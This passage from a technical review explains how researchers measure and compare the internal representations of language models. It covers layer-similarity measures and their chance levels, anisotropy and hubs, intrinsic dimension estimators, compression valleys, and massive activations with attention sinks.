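Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, also ignores stretching, since the next layer's weights could undo it. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores stretching gives every space the same score when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items, as long as the items' vectors are linearly independent. A useful comparison for a model with 4,096 numbers per vector would need well over 4,096 texts.

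### Similarity by chance

Even unrelated spaces have some similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected neighbourhood overlap for independent vectors is

`k / (n − 1)`

With ten neighbours and 2,048 texts, the chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is about 0.005, whatever the width of the model. For CKA, the chance level rises with the ratio of coordinates to texts, so wide models can look similar just because they are wide.

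Picking the best pair of layers inflates similarity scores, just as picking the best layer inflates probe accuracy. Comparing each layer of a 32-layer model with each layer of a 42-layer model gives 1,344 scores. Deeper models have more pairs to compare, so their maximum scores tend to be higher.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They reassign one model's vectors to the wrong texts at random, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is a score that at most about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

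`s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)`

If the original score is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2. A study that reports its best pair of layers must also pick the best pair in every shuffle, or the correction will be too weak.

They tested this on 204 pairs of language and vision models. Earlier work had found that more capable language models resembled vision models more, and had taken this as a sign that all models are converging on a common representation of the world. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability ranking was 0.86 before the correction and only 0.45 after it, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. After the correction, more capable language models still matched vision models better on which items are neighbours, but the trend was weaker for how far apart the items are.

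### When all vectors point the same way

Take three vectors with a large shared component:

- a = (100, 1, 0)
- b = (100, 0, 1)
- c = (100, 1, 0.2)

The cosine between any two of the vectors is above 0.999, so they all appear nearly identical. Without the first coordinate, a and b have a cosine of 0, while a and c still have one of about 0.98. With it, the cosines differ only from the fourth decimal place onward. The nearest neighbour of a is c in both cases, so the ranking can stay the same even when the cosines themselves are useless as a measure of how similar two texts are.

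Researchers call this tendency to point in a few shared directions anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, an early decoder-only model, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would normally suggest that context hardly matters. But if random words average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than random words, which suggests the opposite. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average from that layer's results.

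Newer models are no less anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models, including the Qwen3 family, and found average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers where languages mixed most.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives a more geometric picture by averaging the vectors for each token in the vocabulary and measuring how these averages spread around their common centre. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, their typical distance from the centre was about 0.8 times the centre's distance from zero. By the last layer, this ratio was 0.3. In Gemma-2, it started above 1 and settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers. If the deviations from the centre have equal length and are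 at right angles to it and to each other, a ratio of r corresponds to a cosine of

`1 / (1 + r²)`

which gives 0.61 for 0.8 and 0.92 for 0.3. That is close to what Ethayarajh found in GPT-2.

### When a few coordinates vary the most

In the example above, the first coordinate is the same for all three vectors. If c is changed to (110, 1, 0.2), the Euclidean distance from a to b is still 1.4, but the distance from a to c is now 10, so b becomes the nearest neighbour of a. Subtracting the mean of the three vectors leaves every distance unchanged, because it moves them all by the same amount. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the distances from a to 3.1 for b and 2.2 for c, which makes c the nearest neighbour again.

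In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found both problems in GPT-2, BERT and two other models of that period. Cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each contributed. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. When they removed the largest contributor from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones, so a single coordinate had almost entirely determined which words counted as similar. The dominant coordinates were strongly affected by full stops and by the first position in the text.

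The researchers also tried several corrections and compared the resulting cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much. Standardising, which also divides by the standard deviation, helped in almost every layer. Simple corrections like these removed an apparent drop in quality towards the end of the network, so that the later layers matched the human ratings as well as the middle ones, or better. At least for word similarity in these older models, much of the apparent advantage of the middle layers came from how researchers measured distance.

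It is less clear whether the model uses the dominant coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that extreme coordinates in the last layer of newer models help predict frequent words. Most of the extreme coordinates in Pythia-12B's last layer were not extreme in earlier layers, so a correction designed for the last layer may not work in the middle layers.

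### Whether centring and rescaling help in newer models

Two models can have the same average cosine for different reasons. Holmström and colleagues report an average of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but at the layer they examined, 98% of the variance spanned 3,477 principal directions in OPT and only two in Qwen3. OPT's vectors share a large offset and vary in many directions around it, so subtracting the mean should remove most of the similarity. Qwen3's vectors vary mainly along two directions, which would still dominate the distances after the mean is subtracted.

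Li and Subramani found similar differences between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has activations of around 8,000 (a later section discusses these massive activations), and one or two directions account for most of the variance in its middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations grow gradually to about 30 or 40, and the variance is spread over hundreds of directions at every depth.

Directions with little variance can still hold a lot of information. In Qwen3 and two other model families, some layers had nearly all their variance in two directions. In those layers, a classifier restricted to the two directions could not identify which language a token came from, while a classifier restricted to the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Euclidean distances would barely reflect differences in language there, because they depend mostly on the two high-variance directions.

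Centring has little effect on how far languages mix among nearest neighbours. Holmström and colleagues measured this mixing among each token's five nearest neighbours, using an index from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean changed the index by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models. This fits the example with a, b and c, where the large first coordinate did not change the ranking. However, the index depends only on the neighbours' languages, so individual neighbours could change without affecting it.

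Their results for CKA are harder to explain. CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all the models, and even OPT, whose training data were mostly English, scored 0.58. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all the vectors share, but CKA subtracts the mean, so a constant offset cannot be the reason. The chance effect that Gröger and colleagues describe may have contributed, since the study used 1,012 sentences and vectors of up to 5,120 numbers.

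Centring can even make a model's vectors match other data less well. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Across all groups, centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 at layer 17. But it lowered the correlation by 0.04 to 0.08 in each of three comparisons within one type of group, such as combinations of age and political party. The analysis depended on the comparisons within types, so the paper used the vectors without centring.

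Standardising also has a drawback, because it gives a coordinate that is mostly noise the same weight as one with a strong signal. Kornblith and colleagues argue that large directions should get more weight, since networks trained from different starting points develop similar ones. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) warns that the dominant directions in language models may reflect syntax and word frequency more than meaning. Neither correction is right for every model, and a comparison of layers is more convincing if it gives the same result with and without them. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average cosine and the number of important directions with any similarity score.

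### Points that are close to everything

Some items appear in far more neighbour lists than others. Since every item has k neighbours, an item appears in k lists on average. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, set k to 10 and counted an item as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists.

Hubs can arise just because a space has many dimensions. If the coordinates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between two points is 2d on average, where d is the number of dimensions. In 300 dimensions, most distances are therefore close to the square root of 600, or about 24.5. Nielsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 such distances and found none below 20. When all distances are nearly equal, small differences determine which point is nearest. A point at distance r from the centre has an average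 squared distance of r² + d to the others, so a point slightly closer to the centre than usual is also slightly closer to the other points. It becomes a neighbour of very many points without being similar to any of them in particular. Nielsen and colleagues call such points nuisance hubs.

Next-token prediction also produces hubs, but of a different kind. The model compares the vector for a context with every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers treated the ten most probable tokens as the context's neighbours. They proved that distances based on these probabilities do not bunch together as the number of dimensions increases, unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Hubs still appeared in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had at least one token that was among the ten most probable in over 10,000 of 50,000 contexts.

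The top hubs were line breaks, commas and words such as "the" and "and". Hubs tended to be tokens that were common in the kind of text the model was processing. For Pythia on a mixed collection of texts, the number of nearest-neighbour lists a hub appeared in had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Removing these hubs would remove something useful the model has learned about language.

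When Nielsen and colleagues instead compared contexts with each other by Euclidean distance, the hubs were neighbours of texts that they did not resemble in meaning. When they compared the rows of the unembedding matrix, the hubs included strings of spaces and line breaks and were unrelated to word frequency. For comparisons like these, which researchers who study meaning usually make, Nielsen and colleagues recommend methods that reduce hubs. One such method, local scaling, adjusts each distance according to how far both points are from their own neighbours, so a point that is close to everything is less likely to count as a nearest neighbour.

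Hubs can also inflate the agreement between layers. If one text is among the ten nearest neighbours of all the others at two layers, it alone adds 0.1 to the overlap, about 20 times the chance level for 2,048 texts. Shuffling does not correct for this, because it breaks the match between the hub at one layer and the hub at the other. In Wolfram and Schein's example, a fragment of advertising code is among the neighbours of the climbing text at both depths, and it may be such a hub. It is uncertain how common hubs are in the middle layers, since Nielsen and colleagues took their context vectors from the last layer.

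## Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

Distances between neighbours can also show how many independent coordinates a layer's vectors use. The residual stream may have 4,096 numbers per position, but the vectors for ordinary text lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, much as a rolled-up sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a small patch of it. In many transformers, this number rises in the early or middle layers and then falls. Researchers disagree about whether meaning is clearest while the dimension is high or after it has fallen.

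### An estimate from two neighbours

The most common estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances `r_1` and `r_2` from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. It uses their ratio:

`μ = r_2 / r_1`

Suppose the points around a given point are spread evenly, at least as far as the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of radius `r_2`. In two dimensions, a circle with half that radius covers a quarter of the area, so the first neighbour is often much closer than the second. In 12 dimensions, a ball with half the radius has only 1/4,096 of the volume, so the two distances are nearly always similar. In d dimensions, the general rule is

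`P(ratio > μ) = μ^(−d)`

The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. For n points, it is

`d = n / Σ ln μ_i`

For example, if five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.08, 1.20 and 1.02, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.077, 0.182 and 0.020. These add up to 0.423, so the estimated dimension is 5 divided by 0.423, or about 12. Five points are far too few in practice, because the standard error is roughly d divided by the square root of n, or about 5 here. Leaving out the ratio of 1.20 would raise the estimate to almost 17. With 10,000 points, the standard error falls to about 1% of the estimate if the ratios are independent.

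Adding the same vector to every point leaves the ratios unchanged, so a constant offset, one of the causes of anisotropy, does not affect the estimate. A few coordinates with very large variance can still affect it, because they dominate the distances.

### Why scale matters

The measured intrinsic dimension of a language model's vectors depends on scale, as it does for a crumpled sheet of rough paper. The paper is a three-dimensional tangle of fibres under a microscope, a two-dimensional surface over a centimetre or so, and a three-dimensional ball from across the room. With the vectors, noise can hide the surface at small scales, and curvature and uneven density distort the estimate at large ones.

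TwoNN measures dimension at the smallest possible scale, so noise tends to push its estimates up. Discarding points at random can reduce this effect because it increases the distance between nearest neighbours. Valeriani and colleagues kept a quarter of their points because the estimates were most stable when they kept between an eighth and a half.

GRIDE, a newer estimator, keeps all the points and compares more distant neighbours:

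`μ = r_2k / r_k`

With k = 1, this is TwoNN. For larger k, the idea is that the number of neighbours within a given distance grows with the d-th power of that distance, so doubling the count multiplies the distance by about `2^(1/d)`. If the 64th neighbour is 1.06 times as far away as the 32nd, the dimension is about ln 2 / ln 1.06, or 12. The full method finds the d that best fits all the ratios, using the density

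`f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1))`

where `B(k,k)`, the beta function, is a constant for any given k.

To choose k, researchers repeat the estimate for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a range where it hardly changes. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) picked this range by eye and usually chose a k of around 32. They used the same k for all layers of a model on a given collection of texts, and halving or doubling it changed the curves very little.

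### Information imbalance

Dimension alone does not show whether two layers arrange the texts in the same way. Neighbourhood overlap is one way to check, but it ignores near misses. If a text's nearest neighbour at one layer is its 11th nearest at the next, an overlap based on ten neighbours counts it as lost. Information imbalance uses the rank instead:

`Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) · Σ r_ij^B`, summed over pairs where j is the nearest neighbour of i in A

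Here N is the number of points, and `r_ij^B` is the rank of j among the neighbours of i in space B. With 1,000 points and a mean rank of 5, the result is 2 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.01. If the neighbours in A are unrelated to those in B, the mean rank is about 500 and the result is about 1. A low value means A predicts B well.

The measure can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number x and its square. Nearby numbers have similar squares, so x predicts x². But 3 and −3 are far apart and have the same square, so x² predicts x less well.

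### The first results, from proteins and images

Valeriani and colleagues described the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension in transformers trained on protein sequences and images. They averaged the token vectors of each protein or image and used TwoNN to estimate the dimension at every layer. In three protein models of increasing size, the dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 within roughly the first third of the layers. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again at the end.

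The researchers measured how well each layer captured meaning by checking whether nearest neighbours had the same label. For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group of proteins with similar structure and common ancestry. They excluded close relatives so that nearly identical sequences could not inflate the score. The share of neighbours with the same label rose through the layers where intrinsic dimension peaked, reached about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers that followed, and fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer.

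The dimension fell much less in the image models. In the largest one, it dropped from 32 to about 22 at a relative depth of 40%, then rose to a second, lower peak. The share of an image's neighbours in the same category was highest around the same depth, at 0.35. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that a minimum in the dimension curve can identify the most meaningful layer without labels.

The test on text was only preliminary. In Llama-2-70B, the intrinsic dimension curve had three peaks and two minima. Neighbouring sentences in the model's representation most often shared the same sentiment, positive or negative, at the first minimum, 30% of the way through the layers. This matches the other results, but the test covered only one property in one language model.

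### A peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues studied text much more thoroughly, using five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia). All five have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections: novels, Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection called the Pile. A sequence could end in the middle of a sentence, and they used the vector of its last token to represent the whole sequence.

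The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, a tiny fraction of 4,096. In four of the models, it began to rise steeply around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20, so the peak spanned about 20% to 60% of the network's depth. In OPT, the peak ran from layer 17 to 23. Every model also had a second peak near the end, lower than the first except in OLMo. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models tested at that length.

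Later work found the same general shape. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used TwoNN on 100-word sequences and found a peak in the middle layers of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The peak therefore does not depend on GRIDE or on very short texts, though some of the same researchers worked on both studies. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak dimensions of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models with vectors of 768 to 2,048 numbers. The dimension did not increase in proportion to the length of the vectors.

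The peak develops during training. Cheng and colleagues compared successive saved versions of Pythia and found that the dimension grew and the peak became sharper as training progressed. Trained models had little or no peak on shuffled text. Because the shuffled text contained the same words at the same frequencies, Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the peak comes from processing language.

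Texts also had different neighbours at the peak than at the first layer, as shown by the high information imbalance from the peak layers to the first layer. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the information in the input, which is a stronger claim than the measure supports. A vector can still contain information that no longer determines which texts are closest. Also, at the first layer the last token's vector reflects little besides that token, so its neighbours have to change once attention brings in the context.

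The peak layers of different models predicted each other's neighbours well. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models better than the other way round. Some layers outside the peaks also matched well, so a match between two models is not enough to identify a peak.

### When shuffling raises the dimension

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues found that shuffling had the opposite effect. They measured the dimension of the 1,024 token vectors of a single text, whereas Cheng and colleagues used one vector from each of many texts. The dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers, but the more they shuffled a text, the higher the peak. They tested four models and averaged the results over 2,244 texts.

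Their explanation is that the tokens of one coherent text are related in meaning, which keeps the dimension at around 10, and that shuffling weakens those relations. The last tokens of many unrelated texts have a dimension of around 40 because they reflect the variety of the whole collection. The two studies also shuffled differently. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the words within a text, so its topic could still be guessed, while Cheng and colleagues shuffled an entire collection before cutting it into sequences.

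Studies also found opposite relations between intrinsic dimension and prediction. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, so lower values mean better predictions. Viswanathan and colleagues found that texts with higher surprisal had a higher dimension. Cheng and colleagues compared models on collections of text and found that a higher peak in dimension tended to go with lower surprisal. These findings are compatible because the first compares texts for a given model, while the second compares models across many texts. Together, they show that a high dimension is not a general sign of meaning or of its absence.

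### What probes find at the peak

To find out what the peak layers encode, Cheng and colleagues trained nonlinear probes with 200 hidden units on five tasks.

| Task | What the probe has to find | Accuracy around the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls into | Starts to fall sharply near the beginning of the peak |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Falls, then tends to recover after the peak |
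| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Reaches its highest level or close to it |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Reaches its highest level or close to it |
| Odd man out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | Reaches its highest level or close to it |

One example from the last task is "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility." The sentence is grammatical, so a probe has to use the context to detect that "chalk" does not belong.

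Linear classifiers that detected toxic comments or positive film reviews also reached nearly their best accuracy within the peak. In OPT, where the peak comes late, the probes for syntax and meaning levelled off later too. This makes it less likely that the peak and the levelling off coincide only because both happen near the middle layers.

After the peak, accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tasks mostly stayed level, so the peak layers had no clear advantage over the later ones on these tasks.

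The probing also has weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues repeated it with randomly shuffled labels and got chance accuracy, which they take as evidence that the probes were selective. But no probe, however powerful, could predict random labels for new sentences. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gave each word a fixed random tag, was a harder test. Cheng and colleagues also left out five tasks from the same set. Accuracy was close to perfect at every layer on three of them, and they found the results of the other two hard to interpret. Baroni and colleagues repeated the three syntactic and semantic tasks on their six models and found that accuracy tended to be highest within the peak, though they call the results "somewhat noisy".

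The timing of the peak may matter more than its height. Across the 15 combinations of five models and three collections, surprisal was lower when the peak started earlier (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). The correlation with height was −0.46, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that analyses its input earlier has more layers left to refine its prediction. However, the 15 points come from only five models, so they are not independent, and an unusual model such as OPT can strongly affect the result. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models on multiple-choice questions and also found earlier peaks in models that performed well.

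### Nested sentences

If the peak reflects the analysis of sentence structure, sentences with more structure should have a higher dimension there. Baroni and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences that differed only in their conjunctions, such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and the same sentence with "that" instead of "and", which nests the second clause inside the first. In the main experiment, each sentence had four clauses.

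The nested sentences had a higher dimension, and in most models the difference appeared at the peak or just before it. The difference was weaker with three clauses and largely absent with two. In five of the six models, information imbalance also became asymmetric near the peak, with nested sentences predicting the neighbours of flat ones better than the reverse. This makes sense because the nested sentence also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling about.

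Other kinds of difficulty were linked to higher dimension at different depths. Sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" are harder for people to read than sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", and they had a higher dimension mainly before the peak. Sentences with an ambiguous relative clause had a slightly higher dimension at most depths. The peak is therefore associated with nesting in particular, rather than with sentence complexity in general.

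Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, for sentences with several clauses, removing a layer in the peak changed more predictions than removing a nearby layer. In Qwen, the drop in matching predictions came just after the peak and only for nested sentences, and in Gemma it was stronger for the flat ones. These results are better evidence than probe results that the model uses what these layers add, but they do not show that the high dimension itself matters.

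### Peak or valley

Valeriani and colleagues locate meaning in the layers where intrinsic dimension is low, while Cheng and colleagues locate it in the layers where intrinsic dimension peaks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from method. They used last tokens and trained probes, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged token vectors and looked at the labels of nearest neighbours.

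Some of the disagreement comes from where each study ends the peak. Cheng and colleagues include part of the descent, up to the curve's first inflection point after the maximum. Valeriani and colleagues write that meaning emerges gradually as the dimension falls and is clearest at the end of the first peak. If accuracy levels off during the descent, Cheng and colleagues can count this as inside the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues can count it as evidence for the valley.

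The depths also overlap, since the minimum in Llama-2-70B was at 30%, well inside the peak of most of the smaller models. Comparing relative depths is unreliable here because Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and the others have 32. Even so, the two studies may differ less on which part of the network to look at than on whether its dimension is high or low.

Pooling is unlikely to explain the rest on its own. Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging lowered the dimension of an image network's representations but kept the general shape of the curve, though that network was not a transformer. Acevedo and colleagues compared the last token, an average of several tokens and a concatenation of them in DeepSeek-V3. They measured how well the neighbours of English sentences predicted those of their Italian translations. The match was strongest in the central layers for all three methods, but averaging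 gave a neighbourhood overlap of up to about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the last token. So pooling changed the strength of the match but not the general region where it was strongest. They did not measure the dimension of those layers, so their results don't show whether it reaches a high or low point there.

For a trained read-out, pooling may matter even less. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a fitted direction for positive and negative sentiment in three models. Averaging over tokens instead of using the last token raised its score by 0.006 to 0.015, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is the maximum. None of the differences was statistically significant.

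The choice between neighbours and probes is a better explanation. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, and m other coordinates vary independently, each with variance 1. The average squared distance between two texts is 2m if they have the same label and 2m + 4 if their labels differ.

| Other coordinates | Same label | Different label | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
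| 5 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 40 | 80 | 84 | 18 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the squared distance between texts with the same label when the other coordinates follow a normal distribution. With 40 of them, the gap of 4 is small compared with this variation, so the nearest neighbours are a poor guide to the label. A probe that has learned to use the first coordinate is right every time in both cases. Measuring by neighbour labels therefore gives higher scores to layers with a low dimension, even if a high-dimensional layer contains exactly the same information. Both studies could then be right about what they measured, with the information becoming readable around the peak and the texts forming clearer groups once the other variation has shrunk.

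The example is invented, but newer results fit it better than they fit the idea that meaning is represented at the peak. Like Cheng and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues used last tokens, but they applied the unembedding matrix to each layer instead of training a probe. This showed which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. On a cause-and-effect task, accuracy rose as the dimension fell after a sharp peak. On science and mathematics questions, the dimension curve was flatter, but accuracy still improved fastest after the peak.

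The comparison is limited because the peak was clear in the outputs of the feed-forward networks, while the residual stream, which Cheng and colleagues measured, changed more smoothly. A multiple-choice prompt also has only a few possible answers, so the fall in dimension may reflect the model settling on an answer letter rather than forming a clearer representation of the question. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between dimension and accuracy as a correlation.

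*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern with trained probes. On reasoning tasks, the dimension fell in the middle layers while the probes became better at identifying an abstract rule across different vocabularies. So trained probes do not always work best where the dimension is high. But the vectors came from models writing out their reasoning, and Viswanathan and colleagues' results show that the measured dimension can depend heavily on the choice of points.

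Studies that compare models with brain activity, covered in a later section, also disagree. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, report that layers with a higher dimension predict brain signals better. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) instead finds that prediction is best after the high-dimensional phase.

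Separating the explanations would require measuring dimension, neighbour labels and probe accuracy on the same texts with both kinds of pooling, which none of these studies does. Until one does, the dimension curve is a poor way to choose a layer in a language model. Valeriani and colleagues' rule would select the first minimum and Cheng and colleagues' results would favour the peak, but a probe may do equally well at both.

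## Compression in the middle layers and the quality of text embeddings

A text embedding is one vector that represents a whole text. Software can compare these vectors to search, sort or group texts. In models trained only to predict the next token, the middle layers often give better embeddings than the last layer. The token vectors in the middle layers look heavily compressed, with nearly all their variation along one direction, and some researchers think this compression is why the embeddings are good. Later work traced most of the compression to a single token with no content, which makes that explanation much less convincing.

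### Entropy and curvature

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over its principal directions. These are at right angles to each other, and each one captures as much as possible of the squared length that the earlier ones left over. If `p_i` is the share of the total squared length along direction i, the entropy is

`H = −Σ p_i ln p_i`

The shares come from the singular values σ of the matrix whose rows are the vectors, with `p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²`. Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives an effective number of directions. Four vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other have four shares of 1/4, an entropy of 1.39 and four effective directions. If two point the same way, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the effective number falls to 2.8. If all four point the same way, the entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1.

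Intrinsic dimension can rise while entropy falls. It depends on the ratios of distances between close neighbours, and one very distant point hardly affects those ratios.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use the measure in two ways. Prompt entropy is the entropy of the token vectors within one text. Dataset entropy is the entropy across texts, each represented by the mean of its token vectors. A text made up of one repeated word should have low prompt entropy, but a collection of such texts, each with a different word, could still have high dataset entropy.

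They also measure curvature, which is how sharply the path through a text's token vectors turns from one token to the next. If `v_k = z_(k+1) − z_k` is the step from token k to the token after it, the average curvature of a text with L tokens is

`C = (1/(L−2)) · Σ arccos( v_(k+1) · v_k / (‖v_(k+1)‖ ‖v_k‖) )`

The path through tokens at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) turns by 0° and then 90°, so its curvature is the average, 45°. If the token vectors were all the same length and at right angles to each other, the curvature would be 120°, because each step would partly reverse the one before.

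### Better embeddings before the last layer

Skean and colleagues took embeddings from every layer of several models and scored them on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3, BERT, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent design instead of attention. Ten tasks involved classification, nine sentence similarity and six clustering. The rest involved reranking search results or deciding whether two texts match.

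On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. A 2% gain could come partly from picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores, but a 16% gain is probably too large to explain that way.

In Pythia, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and recovered towards the end, a pattern researchers call a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models, among those with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. BERT's entropy stayed high at most depths, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. An image model that predicts patches one after another also had a valley, while four image models trained in other ways were most accurate towards the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that the valley comes from learning to predict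 a sequence in order.

The researchers suggest that middle layers produce good embeddings because they keep important context while discarding local detail and noise. Decoder-only models, unlike BERT, cannot attend to later tokens, which may be why such models discard this information in their middle layers. The researchers consider the last layer too specialised in predicting the next token.

As support, they report that all their measures were strongly related to embedding scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, and that lower values of most measures, including entropy, went with better scores. This is weak evidence, because any measure that falls towards the middle of a network and then rises will correlate with a score that peaks there.

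Some of their other results fit the explanation poorly. BERT and Mamba also gave better embeddings before the last layer than at it, although neither has a valley as deep as Pythia's. Two versions of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings were more robust to typing errors than the original, but one had higher prompt entropy and the other lower.

The theory also assumes that all token vectors have length 1, which isn't true in real models. Skean and colleagues use this assumption to prove that when prompt entropy is close to its minimum, dataset entropy grows more slowly, so different texts are harder to tell apart. When all the vectors have length 1, prompt entropy is near zero only if they lie along nearly the same line. But if one vector is much longer than the others, prompt entropy can be near zero even though the tokens are all different.

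### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many models, a few tokens, usually including the first in the text, have values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than typical. Researchers call these values massive activations.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these extreme values to one or two early feed-forward networks, which write them into a handful of coordinates. Later layers add far smaller amounts to these coordinates, so the extreme values persist until layers near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear at layers 35 and 36, so they are present in most of the network, not just around its midpoint.

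For the affected coordinates, the feed-forward network behaves approximately like

`f_k ≈ λ_k · (s · h)²`

where `h` is the rescaled input, `s` is a direction that all these coordinates share and `λ_k` is a very large constant. The output is huge if the input points along `s` and modest otherwise. This explains why only a few tokens have massive activations, and why the coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions.

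The same tokens often become attention sinks, which means they receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. The rescaling before attention turns a vector with a few enormous entries into almost the same vector every time, so attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, can learn to recognise it. The sink token contributes almost nothing to a head's output, so a head that attends to it has little effect on the other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this limits mixing between tokens, which would otherwise make their vectors too similar.

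In Llama and Mistral, the first token is a special beginning-of-sequence token. Because of causal attention, its vector at a given layer is the same for every text, so it cannot hold information about the text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that Qwen and Pythia do not add such a token, so their first token is an ordinary one.

### How one vector can cause the valley

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a massive activation must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

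`σ_1² ≥ M + αR`

where α is the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The proof is short. `σ_1²` is the largest total squared length that any single direction can capture, and the first token's own direction already captures M from that token and αR from the rest. Since the total is M + R, the main direction's share is at least

`p_1 ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)`

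Suppose the vectors of 100 tokens are all at right angles to each other, so α is 0. The first vector can have any length, and the other 99 have length 1.

| Length of the first vector | Share of the main direction | Entropy | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.61 | 100 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 2.98 | 20 |
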